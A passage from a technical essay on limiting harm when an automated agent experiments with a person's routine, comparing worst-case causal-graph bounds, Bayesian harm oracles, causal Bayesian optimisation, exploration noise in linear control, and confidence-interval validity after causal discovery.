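Hidden common causes are a bigger problem. IDA assumes there are none, but Reiser's agent allows for them. Suppose one candidate graph includes an unrecorded cause of both exercise and mood, such as the amount of free time. No adjustment set can then remove its influence, and in a linear model the records are compatible with any effect of exercise. The interval runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, so the permitted change is zero in both directions. Applied strictly, the worst-case rule would prevent such an agent from running its first experiment.

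The agent therefore needs information from outside the diary. Trials on other people might provide an interval for the effect, or an expert might say that an hour of exercise never changes expected mood by more than two points. With l = −2 and u = 2, the first permitted change is 0.3 / 2 = 0.15 hours, or nine minutes. With a Lipschitz constant of two points per hour, SafeOpt would take a step of the same size from a baseline 0.3 points above its threshold, so the causal model gives the agent no advantage for its first step. Once the agent has randomised exercise, it can estimate the effect from the results without an adjustment set, and the permitted range then grows.

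This strict behaviour is still better than leaving free time out of every graph, which would give the agent narrow intervals and a wide permitted range, neither of them justified. According to the survey *Causal Bayesian Optimization*, a sound method falls back on a vague starting belief when the graph is correct but the data can't determine an effect, whereas a method that estimates the effect under a wrong graph is both biased and overconfident.

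### Weighting the graphs by probability

Under the worst-case rule, a single improbable graph can determine the permitted range. If a third candidate has a probability of 0.1% and its estimated effect of exercise is −3 points per hour, the permitted rise drops from 30 minutes to 6. Weighting each graph by its posterior probability (its probability given the data) would prevent this.

The simplest version of the rule averages the effects across the graphs. With equal weights on the confounder and mediator graphs, the average effect is (0.4 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.05 points per hour. A limit of 0.3 points on the expected loss then permits six extra hours of exercise. If stress is a mediator, those six hours lower mood by three points, ten times the limit. If the confounder graph has a probability of 5/9, the average effect is zero and the rule sets no limit in either direction, even though less exercise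 lowers mood under the confounder graph and more exercise lowers it under the mediator graph.

A more careful version averages only the losses, so a gain under one graph can't offset a loss under another. The table shows all three rules. It uses the central estimates for the two averages and leaves out the limits set by past data.

| Probability of mediator graph | Worst case | Average effect | Average loss |
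|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Up 0.5 h, down 0.6 h | Up 6 h, down without limit | Up 1.2 h, down 1.5 h |
| 10% | Up 0.5 h, down 0.6 h | Up without limit, down 0.97 h | Up 6 h, down 0.83 h |
| 1% | Up 0.5 h, down 0.6 h | Up without limit, down 0.77 h | Up 60 h, down 0.76 h |

Averaging losses is much safer than averaging effects, but at 50% it still permits a rise that would cause a loss of 0.6 points, twice the limit, if stress is a mediator.

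A company that limits only the average loss across its users can still harm some of them repeatedly. If stress is a mediator for half of the users and a confounder for the rest, the average loss stays within the limit. But each user's graph stays the same from day to day, so a user for whom exercise is harmful is worse off in every experiment.

The weights are also questionable, because the confounder and mediator graphs fit the diary equally well. Unless the agent makes an assumption that separates them, a thousand more days of records would leave their relative probabilities where the designer first set them. An average computed before the first experiment therefore depends heavily on the designer's guess.

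### A worst case over the plausible theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, keep the worst-case rule but use probabilities to decide which models the rule covers. They call each model a theory. A theory is a complete probability distribution over the observations, so in the exercise example it would be a graph together with its effect sizes. Harm can be any event that either happens or doesn't.

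The candidate causal models are ranked by posterior probability. A model is kept if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it. The agent may take an action only if the probability of harm is acceptably low under every model kept.

Their Proposition 4.5 states that if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest harm probability in the set never falls below the true one. The proof uses the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability, which doesn't grow on average when the true theory generates the data. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this inverse ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Otherwise, the true theory's posterior probability stays above δ times its prior, which is enough to keep it in the set. The same set can therefore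 also bound the expected loss.

If we treat the two graphs for now as complete theories with a prior probability of one half each, and set δ to 5%, α must be just under 0.025. The agent then drops the mediator graph once its probability falls below about 2.5%. The range would be the same as under the worst-case rule in the first two rows of the table, but in the third the model would no longer limit the rise. The far-fetched graph with a probability of 0.1% would also drop out if it had started at 10%, but not if the designer had given it 0.1% from the beginning, because α would then have to be below 0.00005 to allow for the possibility that it was true.

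The result holds at all times at once, so the agent can check the set before every experiment. It holds even when observations depend on each other, as they do when the agent uses earlier results to choose its experiments. Two theories can also predict exactly the same data, as the confounder and mediator graphs do for passive records. However, the true theory must be on the list with a prior probability above zero.

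Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations and theories that all make different predictions. The agent multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under it and picks the theory with the largest product. In Proposition 3.3, they prove that after some finite number of observations, this theory's harm probability is at least as high as the true one, but they don't say how many observations that takes. Suppose the chance of harm is 2% under a theory with a posterior probability of 99%, and 90% under a theory with a posterior probability of 1%. The products are 0.0198 and 0.009, so the agent would accept 2% as its upper bound. If the second theory is true, that bound is far too low, and the agent can't tell whether it has collected enough data.

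Proposition 4.5 avoids this problem but can be extremely cautious, because the true theory's prior probability shrinks as the list grows. With two graphs and 100 possible effect sizes for each, a uniform prior assigns each theory a probability of 1/200, and α must be below 0.00025. The proof for the permitted range needed no correction for the number of graphs because it took the list as given. Here the agent itself shortens the list, and the number of theories matters through the prior.

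The paper shows the effect in an experiment where an agent repeatedly chose from ten actions, each with ten yes-or-no features. The reward depended on which features counted, and the agent initially considered all 1,024 possibilities equally likely. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the system "exploded" and the run ended, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. Each run had at most 25 steps, and the team compared several safeguards across 10,000 runs.

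With α close to zero, the safeguard based on Proposition 4.5 rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. The guarantee requires α to be this small. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 5%, α must be below 0.00005, and at the start every theory passes the test. With α close to 1, the safeguard rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values it did about as well as a safeguard that averaged the probability of harm over all theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment gives little reason to prefer the more complicated Proposition 4.5 safeguard at settings where the agent can still earn much reward.

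The share of cases in which the bound holds can also be misleading. For larger values of α, the safeguard overestimated the probability of harm more often than the theoretical minimum. But for actions with a true harm probability of 50%, its estimate was usually too low. Most of its correct bounds were on the safer actions, where they mattered least.

Bengio and colleagues list the overcaution as an open problem, along with the difficulty of computing the posterior probabilities and searching for the most cautious theory while the agent is running. The computing problems don't arise in the example with three diary variables, but they would with a dozen.

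### Constrained causal Bayesian optimisation

Aglietti and colleagues' constrained method, which looks for the best intervention that keeps other variables within limits, handles the risk of breaking a limit differently. In its basic version, it gives each intervention the score

expected improvement × probability that the limits hold / number of variables changed.

A low probability of staying within the limits therefore reduces an intervention's score but doesn't rule out the intervention. Suppose a three-hour workout has an expected improvement of 2 points and a 40% chance of respecting the limits, while a half-hour walk has an expected improvement of 0.5 points and a 95% chance. Their scores are 0.8 and 0.475, so the method would try the workout, even though it will probably break a limit. An agent could instead use the score only to choose among experiments within the permitted range.

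Aglietti and colleagues tested the method on a medical model in which aspirin, statins and calorie intake affect a marker for prostate cancer, requiring body mass index to stay below 25. With 100 initial observational records, the version that made most use of the causal model kept every intervention within the limit. With only ten records, its uncertainty estimates were wrong and it failed to find the best intervention, while a method that ignored the causal graph did better than all the causal versions.

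Aglietti and colleagues assume the graph is correct, but acknowledge that a wrong one could give the method inaccurate starting beliefs and make it discard the best intervention before the search begins. A wrong graph could also hide a harm. Suppose the designer adds a limit on stress to the exercise example and supplies the confounder graph. In that graph exercise has no effect on stress, so if average stress in the records is within the limit, the limit appears to hold for any amount of exercise. If stress is really a mediator, each extra hour of exercise adds 0.9 points of stress. The method measures stress after every trial and could correct the error, but only after the first person had gone through the experiment.

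Later methods no longer assume that the graph is known, but they still don't limit harm. *Graph Agnostic Causal Bayesian Optimisation* (Mukherjee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts with all acyclic graphs equally likely, keeps the plausible ones as data arrive, and chooses the action with the highest forecast under any of them. In the exercise example, the forecast gain is 0.4 points for an extra hour under the confounder graph and 0.5 points for an hour less under the mediator graph. An agent using this method would therefore tell the person to stop exercising. If the confounder graph is correct, the person would lose 0.4 points, which is over the limit.

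*Transferring Information Across Interventions in Causal Bayesian Optimization* (Javidian, 2026) presents a method that tracks uncertainty about effect sizes, which Reiser's agent does not, but assumes one known graph, whereas Reiser's agent considers several. Different interventions often work through the same causal links, so the method also uses results from one intervention to improve forecasts for others. For example, if exercise affects mood through sleep, a trial of an earlier bedtime that reveals how sleep affects mood also narrows the forecast for exercise. A worst-case agent could do the same calculation separately for each candidate graph, and its permitted range for exercise might then grow without any experiment on exercise.

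In *Causal Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Causal Graphs*, Durand, Annadani and colleagues (2025) present a method that learns only which variables directly affect the outcome. They show that this is enough to find the best intervention if the agent can set all of those variables and no hidden cause affects the outcome. Learning only the direct causes lets the method handle at least 100 variables, but it isn't enough for a harm limit when the agent can set only some of those causes. In both the confounder graph and the mediator graph, exercise and stress are the direct causes of mood. An agent that knew this still wouldn't know whether another hour of exercise would raise or lower the person's mood if the agent didn't also set stress.

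## Choosing the size and frequency of the random values

The permitted range sets how far the agent may move a variable, but the agent still has to decide which values within the range to try, and how often. Small, occasional changes can do more harm in total than larger, more frequent ones, because the agent learns so little from each that it needs many more of them.

### What a larger step buys

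Suppose a coin decides each day whether a person exercises r hours more than usual or r hours less. The agent takes the difference in average mood between the two kinds of day and divides it by 2r. This gives an estimate of the slope, the change in mood per extra hour. If the noise in mood is independent from day to day and has variance σ², the precision after n days follows in three steps:

1. Each average covers about n/2 days, so its variance is 2σ²/n.
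2. The difference between the averages has variance 4σ²/n.
3. Dividing by 2r divides the variance by 4r², which leaves σ² / (n r²).

Halving r therefore means four times as many days for the same precision. With σ = 1 point of mood, a standard error of 0.1 requires n r² = 100, so the agent needs 100 days with steps of an hour or 400 days with steps of half an hour. Which of the two does less harm depends on how one counts it:

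| Expected harm, in points of mood | r = 0.5 hours, 400 days | r = 1 hour, 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Largest loss on one day (slope 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Total losses minus gains, straight line | 0 | 0 |
| Total losses minus gains, curvature −0.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Total losses, gains ignored (straight line, slope 0.4) | 40 | 20 |

If the effect of exercise is a straight line, gains on days with more exercise exactly offset losses on days with less. With a curvature of −0.2, the slope falls by 0.2 for each extra hour, so losses exceed gains by an average of 0.1r² points per day. Over n days, the net loss is 0.1 · n r². The target precision fixes n r² at 100, so this loss is 10 points whatever the step size r. If gains don't offset losses, half the days lose 0.4r points each, for a total of 20/r, so larger steps do less harm overall.

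Limiting the loss on any one day favours small steps, but limiting the total loss favours large ones, so an agent under both limits should take the largest step that the daily limit allows. In the earlier exercise example, the agent could add up to 30 minutes or remove up to 36, so it should use steps of about half an hour in either direction.

The agent rarely needs the precision of a 400-day experiment. To rule out the mediator graph in that example, it needed an interval from about −0.2 to 0.9, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.28. With half-hour steps, this takes 51 days. If the permitted range then doubles, each further day at the new limit provides as much information as four earlier days.

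Small steps also make it harder to detect curvature, which would mean the effect isn't a straight line. The agent can test for curvature by adding days with the usual hour of exercise and comparing their average outcome with that of the other days. With a curvature of −0.2, the gap is 0.1 points for one-hour steps and 0.025 points for half-hour steps. To make the gap twice its standard error, the agent needs 1,600 days with one-hour steps but 25,600 days, about 70 years, with half-hour steps, so it can't realistically test for curvature if it is confined to half-hour steps.

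### Using one value only rarely

Reiser's agent draws the median with probability ε instead of tossing a fair coin. If the median and the supposedly best value are d apart, the variance of the estimated slope is

σ² / (n d² ε(1 − ε)).

The product ε(1 − ε) is 0.25 when ε = 0.5 and about 0.0625 when ε = 0.067, which ε reaches after 200 steps. The agent then needs four times as many interventions to get the same precision as at ε = 0.5. Over the 50 interventions of a simulated run, the expected split of 11 to 39 gives the agent as much information as 34 evenly split interventions.

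The schedule causes more trouble in the long run. Because ε shrinks by 1% at every step, the expected number of median draws approaches a limit of about 13 if the agent intervenes on every fourth step. After the first 50 interventions, the agent can expect fewer than two more median draws, however long it runs, so its comparison hardly improves. The median is also only half as far from the best value as the opposite end of the range is, which again quadruples the number of interventions needed.

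A designer could instead keep the person's usual routine on most days and use the risky value rarely. Suppose an extra half hour of exercise lowers expected mood by 0.2 points, and the agent again wants a standard error of 0.1:

| Chance of the extra half hour | Days needed | Days with extra exercise | Average loss per day | Loss on a day with extra exercise | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
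| 50% | 1,600 | 800 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 160 |
| 6.7% | 6,400 | about 430 | 0.013 | 0.2 | about 86 |

The average daily loss falls by 87%, but the loss on a day with extra exercise is unchanged. The total loss is 80 / (1 − ε), so running a longer experiment with a smaller ε cannot bring it below 80 points.

*Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025) proves a general version of this conflict for settings in which treating one person can affect others. Reducing the error in an estimated effect forces total regret up, and vice versa. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (2026) therefore looks for Pareto-optimal designs, in which neither regret nor estimation error can be reduced without increasing the other. Such a design can still break a daily harm limit, because neither quantity measures harm on the worst day.

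### When effects last beyond the day

The calculations so far assume that nothing carries over from one day to the next. In Reiser's simulated systems, every variable carried over between 30% and 60% of its previous value. If mood carries over 60%, a loss of 0.2 points today leaves a loss of 0.12 tomorrow. Two harmful draws in a row then lower expected mood by 0.32 points, which exceeds the earlier limit of 0.3 even though each draw was acceptable by itself. A long run of harmful draws would bring the loss close to 0.2 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5 points.

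To stay within the limit during any such run, the agent has to multiply its largest step by 1 − 0.6, which reduces it from 30 minutes to 12. It can use larger steps if it waits longer between experiments. After four days only 0.6⁴, or about 13%, of the effect remains, so an agent that experiments every fourth day can use steps of 26 minutes. Since information grows with the square of the step, this agent learns about 18% more per month than one that experiments daily, with a quarter of the interventions. If only 30% of the effect on mood carried over to the next day, the daily schedule would be about twice as informative as the four-day one. The agent also has to estimate the carry-over from data, so it should plan with the highest plausible value.

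Liu and Khosravi (2026), in *Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design*, include such delayed effects in the plan itself. Their model predicts each output as a weighted sum of the current input and several past ones. At every step the controller:

1. plans a sequence of inputs, balancing control performance against what the resulting data would teach it;
2. requires every predicted output to stay within the safety limit with high probability, given its uncertainty about the weights;
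3. applies only the first input, updates the weights and plans again.

The controller experiments cautiously while its uncertainty set is wide, then more boldly as the set contracts. Liu and Khosravi also describe a version with bounded random perturbations, which guarantee that the uncertainty keeps shrinking in the long run. The system must be linear and stable, and the safety limit applies to the output before noise.

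*When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) analyses an effect that never fades, the loss of a device's limited thermal margin. A command of size u uses up θu² of the margin and produces a noisy measurement that averages θu. The evidence about θ and the margin used both grow with the sum of u², so the controller can gather only a fixed amount of evidence from a fixed margin, whether it spreads its commands over a week or ten years. Likewise, the total loss from the curved effect above was 10 points for either step size. Waiting would help if the margin used grew faster with u than the evidence did, for instance as u⁴, because many small commands would then provide the same evidence as a few large ones while using less margin.

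### Adding noise to a controller

Control theorists study a similar choice in linear-quadratic control, where the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the control input and noise, and the cost is quadratic in the state and the input. A common method is to estimate the weights, choose each input as though the estimates were correct, and add a random disturbance to it.

Without the disturbance, the agent may never learn the weights. Suppose tomorrow's mood, measured from its usual level, is a times today's mood plus b times today's extra exercise. If the app always sets extra exercise to minus half of today's mood, tomorrow's mood is (a − 0.5b) times today's. The pairs a = 0.9, b = 0.8 and a = 0.6, b = 0.2 both give 0.5, so the agent can't tell from the data whether exercise has a strong or weak effect. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online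 LQR*, use this ambiguity to prove that no algorithm can guarantee total regret that grows more slowly than √T over T steps. Adding bell-curve noise achieves that rate.

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, show how to choose the amount of noise. Leaving out constants, noise with variance v leads to a total regret of

1/v + T · v.

The first term is the loss from acting on imprecise estimates, and the second is the loss from the noise itself. Over 10,000 steps the best variance is 1/√10,000 = 0.01, which makes each term 100. A variance of 1 or 0.0001 would bring the total to about 10,000. If the agent doesn't know how long it will run, it can reduce the variance as 1/√t, which eventually falls much more slowly than Reiser's ε. The formula relies on the loss growing with the square of the estimation error, which holds only when errors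 are small. Mania and colleagues acknowledge that when errors are moderate, a controller designed to tolerate them may be preferable.

Bell-curve noise has no maximum, so an agent that uses it will eventually draw a dangerous value. Dean, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, add noise with a fixed maximum to a safe controller. They design the controller to handle the system's natural disturbances plus the largest disturbance the noise could add. The agent may add the noise only if the controller keeps the state and the input within their limits under every such combined disturbance and every model within the error bounds. The estimation error shrinks as 1 / (size of noise × √T), where T is the number of steps, so an agent that halves the noise needs four times as many steps to reach the same error. In their simulated example,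 the largest noise they could safely add shrank as they tightened the limits and grew as the model became more accurate.

Other papers vary this approach. *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (2017) computes regions around a known safe action from which the agent can draw any sequence of random actions without breaking the limits. Exploring many such regions took fewer samples than exploring one. *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (2021) also uses bounded noise, then adds a phase of pure exploitation.

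Dean and colleagues' guarantee also requires natural disturbances to have a maximum size, and bad news has no obvious maximum. Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, instead keep the expected next state within a limit. In a run of T steps, their algorithm spends about the first √T using a controller already known to be safe, and a coin toss at each step decides whether to add 1/log T to the input or subtract it. If T is 10,000, that means roughly 100 tosses, each moving the input by 0.11. After that, the algorithm adds no noise and uses the best control for its current estimates, but reduces it whenever any model in its confidence set predicts an expected state outside the limit.

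The agent can learn from these cuts because the input is then no longer a fixed multiple of the state, so the agent can tell a and b apart. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in an earlier paper of the same title, call this "free exploration". Their proofs cover only one state variable and one input.

Reducing the size of random draws can mislead an agent that learns by comparing them. If the agent reduces only the upward draws when the person is ill, exercise will be lower on sick days, and a regression of mood on exercise will mix the effect of illness with that of exercise. Reducing upward and downward draws equally on those days avoids the problem.

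### Limits that only a random policy can meet

A designer may want random values for a reason other than learning. Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu (2026), in *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits*, show that randomising can satisfy limits on average outcomes that no fixed action satisfies. Their agent knows the causal graph and cares about several outcomes at once. One of their examples has these expected values:

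| Policy | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Leave X alone | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always set X = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always set X = 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin between X = 0 and X = 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Suppose the first outcome must average at least 0.25. The best fixed policy for the second outcome is then to leave X alone, but the coin toss makes that outcome's average twice as high. If both outcomes had to average at least 0.3, every fixed policy would fail, but setting X = 0 a third of the time and X = 1 otherwise would pass, with an average of 0.33 for each outcome.

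These averages don't limit the harm on a particular day. If the first outcome is a good night's sleep, the person has no chance of it whenever the coin gives X = 0, compared with a 25% chance if the agent had left X alone. A per-step limit of ten percentage points would forbid X = 0, however rarely the agent drew it.

The agent's learning rule adds to the risk because the agent uses the upper ends of its confidence intervals to judge whether a policy meets the limits. A barely tested action therefore counts as acceptable until the data show otherwise. Elahi and colleagues prove that the expected total violation grows more slowly than the number of steps, but large violations can still occur early on. A designer with a per-step limit could let the agent mix only values inside the permitted range, since any mixture of acceptable values is also acceptable. The agent could then choose the proportions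 to satisfy a further limit on an average, such as hours of sleep per week, and use the lower ends of its intervals to judge whether they meet it.

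## When the causal model's uncertainty is too small

The limits described so far rely on the ends of the agent's confidence intervals. In the earlier exercise example, where stress may be a confounder or a mediator, the agent may add up to 30 minutes of exercise because no interval goes below −0.6 points of mood per hour. If the true effect were −1.5, those 30 minutes would lower mood by 0.75 points, well over the allowed 0.3. The limits are therefore reliable only if the intervals have the right coverage, meaning that a 95% interval contains the true effect at least 95% of the time. Coverage is often far lower when an agent learns the causal graph and estimates the effect from the same records.

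### Using the same records twice

Suppose a diary tracks ten unrelated variables. They form 45 pairs, a few of which will correlate by chance. A discovery algorithm draws links between the pairs with the strongest correlations. If the agent then estimates the effects along those links from the same records, it will find strong effects, because it looks only at pairs that happened to correlate strongly. Gradu, Zrnic and colleagues (2022), in *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery*, call this "double dipping".

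A simulation measured how often an ordinary 95% confidence interval is wrong for a link found by a standard discovery algorithm. Each of its 1,000 runs generated independent variables, ran the algorithm and computed the interval for the effect of one link picked at random from the resulting graph. Every true effect was zero, so an interval that excluded zero was an error. Runs that found no links counted as correct. With five variables, the error rate exceeded 5% in small samples. With ten, it exceeded 5% even with 10,000 records.

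A rough calculation shows why 10,000 records aren't enough. At that sample size, the scoring rule adds a link between two unrelated variables about 0.24% of the time. With 45 pairs of variables, it will add at least one false link in about 10% of data sets. The interval for a false link's effect almost always misses the true value of zero, because a correlation strong enough for the rule to add a link is also strong enough for the interval to exclude zero.

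False links of this kind can't make an agent exceed a harm limit, since a variable with no effect does no harm at any value. Errors about real effects are more worrying. Gradu and colleagues found the same pattern, in a milder form, in random graphs with real effects. Chang, Guo and Malinsky (2024), in *Post-selection inference for causal effects after causal discovery*, simulated densely connected systems of ten variables. Intervals that treated the learned graph as certain contained the true effect less than 65% of the time at every sample size tested. A discovery algorithm can miss a link from a confounder, and an agent that doesn't adjust for that confounder may mistake a harmful variable for a helpful one.

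An agent could avoid double dipping by using half the records to choose the graph and the other half to estimate the effect. The resulting interval is valid, but only for the effect in the chosen graph. If the agent chooses the confounder graph when stress is really a mediator, its interval will reliably contain 0.4, even though the true effect is −0.5. Gradu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect they target may be far from the true one when the graph is wrong.

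### What the records can't guarantee

*How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?* (Zhao, 2026) recounts a result that Robins and colleagues proved in 2003. Under the usual assumptions of causal discovery, including faithfulness, no method can produce confidence intervals for a causal effect that are both valid for every system the assumptions allow and sure to shrink to a single value as records accumulate. This holds when there may be hidden common causes, and also when there are none but the causal order of the variables is unknown.

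Weak links are the reason the causal model's uncertainty is too small. A fourth variable in the exercise example could be whether the gym is open, which directly affects only exercise. People exercise more when the gym is open. If exercise causes stress, they are also more stressed on those days, but if stress causes exercise, average stress is the same on open and closed days. The agent can now distinguish the confounder graph from the mediator graph by comparing the two averages.

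How long this takes depends on how much an open gym increases exercise. Suppose the gym opens on half of all days, and stress varies with a standard deviation of one point. If an open gym adds g hours of exercise, the mediator graph predicts that stress will be 0.9g points higher on open days. After n days, the standard error of the difference in average stress between open and closed days is 2/√n, so the predicted difference is twice its standard error after (4 / (0.9g))² days.

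| Exercise added by an open gym | Days needed |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20 |
| 30 minutes | 79 |
| 6 minutes | about 2,000 |
| 1 minute | about 71,000 |

However long the diary, there will be people for whom the gym makes so little difference that the records can't separate the two graphs. For them, the argument runs as follows:

1. The interval must contain −0.5 at least 95% of the time, in case stress is a mediator.
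2. It must contain 0.4 at least 95% of the time, in case stress is a confounder.
3. The records look the same in both cases, so the interval must contain both values at least 90% of the time.
4. An interval that contains both is at least 0.9 points long, so the average length is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 points, whether the diary covers one year or a hundred.

A harm limit on extra exercise depends only on the lower end of the interval, but the same reasoning applies. The lower end must be at or below −0.5 at least 95% of the time, so for these people the agent can safely add at most the 36 minutes calculated earlier for unlimited records, however it analyses the diary.

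A designer could get around this by assuming that every real link has some minimum strength. Zhao cites earlier work showing that the minimum strengths required would rule out a large share of possible systems.

Ignoring the problem can be dangerous. Many discovery algorithms treat a correlation they can't detect as absent. In this example, such an algorithm would detect no difference in stress between open and closed days, infer that exercise doesn't cause stress, and select the confounder graph, in which extra exercise helps.

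### Which weak links matter

To tell whether a weak link leaves an effect undetermined, Zhao deletes the link, lists the graphs that are then equivalent, and compares the effects they give. If the effects differ, Zhao calls the link malignant.

The link from the gym to exercise is malignant. Without it, the confounder and mediator graphs fit the records equally well but give effects of 0.4 and −0.5. The link between exercise and stress is benign, provided the gym has a clear effect on exercise. As the link between exercise and stress weakens, stress matters less both as a confounder and as a mediator, and the two graphs' estimates converge. An agent can check a link with IDA, the earlier method that estimates an effect once per graph. Apart from rare coincidences, a link is malignant exactly when IDA's estimates differ across the graphs that remain after the link is removed.

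In a third group, the graphs agree about the effect when the link is absent but disagree when it is weak. Valid intervals are too long in this group as well. Zhao classified all 26,988 combinations of graph and weak link with five variables, assuming only that the outcome affects none of the other variables. Of these, 53% were malignant, 31% were benign and 16% were in the third group.

Even a benign link causes errors if the agent picks one graph and ignores the other. Suppose the agent has 400 records, the noise in each variable has a standard deviation of 1, and an open gym adds one unit of exercise. One unit of exercise adds 0.1 units of stress, and one unit of stress lowers mood by one. The agent keeps the confounder graph unless the correlation between gym opening and stress is significant at the 5% level. The expected test statistic is about 2, so the agent detects the correlation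 about half the time. If it keeps the confounder graph, it overestimates the effect of exercise by 0.1 on average, and its interval extends only 0.098 on either side of the estimate.

| Graph the agent uses | How often | Coverage of its 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder (wrong) | 48% | 48% |
| Mediator (correct) | 52% | 95% |
| Overall | | 72% |

This is close to the worst case for the rule. Zhao calculates that the rule's worst-case coverage in large samples is at most 0.73 for links of this strength. An agent that instead picks the graph whose predicted independence has the larger p-value does better, with a worst case of at most 0.89. Requiring stronger evidence before rejecting the confounder graph lowers worst-case coverage, to 0.43 at a significance level of 0.1%, because the agent keeps the wrong graph more often.

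These figures apply when the link between exercise and stress is weak and the gym has a strong effect on exercise. The errors are frequent but small, and they shrink as records accumulate, because the agent would detect a larger effect on stress. A valid interval needs little extra width here. In the worst case, it must be at least 27% wider than one computed with the graph known, and Zhao found numerically that about 42% is enough.

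With a malignant link, the error stays large however many records the agent has. In the exercise example, an agent that picks the wrong graph is wrong by 0.9 points per hour. Zhao simulated 20 benign and 20 malignant weak links in five-variable systems. The table shows the results when the weak link had no effect. It gives interval widths as multiples of the width that an analyst who knew the graph would report.

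| Weak link | Records | Lowest coverage when using one graph | Median width of a valid interval | Median width of the union of all intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 500 | 80% | 1.12 | 2.35 |
| Benign | 2,000 | 87% | 1.11 | 2.47 |
| Benign | 8,000 | 94% | 1.11 | 2.47 |
| Malignant | 500 | 26% | 3.95 | 3.20 |
| Malignant | 2,000 | 25% | 5.94 | 3.60 |
| Malignant | 8,000 | 26% | 10.02 | 3.70 |

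When the malignant links had a small real effect, the lowest coverage was between 0.52 and 0.59. More records didn't help in either case, because the choice between the graphs was still close to a guess.

### Keeping every candidate's interval

The last column of the table shows the results when the agent computes one interval per candidate graph and takes their union. This union is valid because it includes the interval computed under the true graph. Zhao proves this at any practical sample size for linear systems with bell-curve noise.

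The union can have gaps. In the exercise example it runs from −0.6 to −0.4 and from 0.3 to 0.5, a total length of 0.4 points. With more records it shrinks towards the two values −0.5 and 0.4. A single interval containing both values can't shrink this far because it has to include everything between them.

The gap doesn't allow the agent to add more exercise, since the permitted increase depends only on the lowest value, −0.6. But it does make the next experiment easier to plan, because the agent only needs to find out whether an hour of exercise lowers mood by at least 0.4 points or raises it by at least 0.3.

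A wrong graph restricts the agent only if it gives the worst value in the set. If stress is really a confounder, the mediator graph is wrong, but it gives the worst value for extra exercise and so restricts the agent until an experiment rules it out.

A coverage of 72% doesn't mean a 28% chance of breaking the limit, because only the worst end of the interval matters. If the interval lies entirely below the true effect, the agent is too cautious about adding exercise and not cautious enough about cutting it. The agent breaks the limit only if it then changes exercise far enough in the direction where the interval is too favourable.

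### Repairs and their costs

Gradu and colleagues offer an alternative to splitting the records. They add random noise to each graph's score before picking the winner, so that no single record has much influence on the choice, and then compute the interval at a stricter confidence level. With 500 records and one of the noise settings they tested, their formula gives a confidence level of about 99.65%, which makes the interval roughly one and a half times as wide as a 95% interval. At equal interval widths, noisy selection found the right graph more often than splitting in almost all the cases they compared. The interval is still for the effect in the selected graph, so it can't protect a harm limit if that graph is wrong.

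Chang and colleagues construct an interval for the true effect. They run the discovery algorithm many times, each time replacing every test result with a random draw centred on the original. With enough runs, at least one will probably have all its results close to their true values, and that run should recover the true graph up to equivalence. They discard runs that give contradictory arrows, then combine the intervals from all the remaining graphs. In their simulations with 500 records, they kept about 7% of runs at the recommended setting, and the combined intervals contained the true effect nearly as often as intervals computed with the true graph known.

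A constant controls how easily the algorithm deletes links. If it is too large, the algorithm drops links from confounders and coverage falls. A designer who wants to limit harm should therefore choose a small value and accept wider intervals.

The method in *Confidence in Causal Inference under Structure Uncertainty in Linear Causal Models* tests, for each possible effect size, whether any graph with that effect fits the records, and it keeps every size that passes. The bootstrap instead repeats the whole analysis on random resamples of the records. In simulated six-variable systems with weak links and a real effect, the bootstrap intervals contained the true effect between 70% and 88% of the time, while the test-based intervals contained it at least 98% of the time. On data for ten proteins, with a conventionally accepted graph taken as the truth, the test-based intervals contained 84 of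 the 90 effects, compared with 66 and 72 for two bootstrap methods. But 67 of the 90 test-based intervals included both zero and nonzero values, so the data often left open whether there was any effect.

Zhao's method, double screening, rejects graphs whose predicted independences conflict with the records and graphs that fit only if the effects along two paths almost cancel out. It then reports one interval that spans the remaining graphs' intervals. This method produced the valid intervals in the simulation table.

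| Method | Covers | Sample size | Main requirement or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy selection | Effect in the selected graph | Any | The graph may be wrong |
| Resampled discovery | True effect | Large, with many runs | A tuning constant, and possibly wide intervals |
| Testing every effect size | True effect | Large, or any in a more cautious version | Equal noise variances, and at most about a dozen variables |
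| Double screening | True effect | Almost any | A known limit on near-cancellation, and few variables |

The three methods that target the true effect assume no hidden common causes. Chang and colleagues suggest that if a graph with hidden causes leaves the effect undetermined, one could report an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity. This interval is valid, but it brings back the earlier problem of an agent that can't run its first experiment.

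A method that rejects graphs can reject all of them. In Zhao's simulations, double screening usually returned an empty set when the assumed limit on near-cancellation was wrong. A carelessly written agent might then leave its permitted range unlimited, because no candidate graph remains to predict a loss and many programs return infinity as the minimum of an empty list. The agent should change nothing when the set is empty.

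### When the model itself is wrong

Better intervals can't help if the records come from a system unlike any of the agent's candidates.

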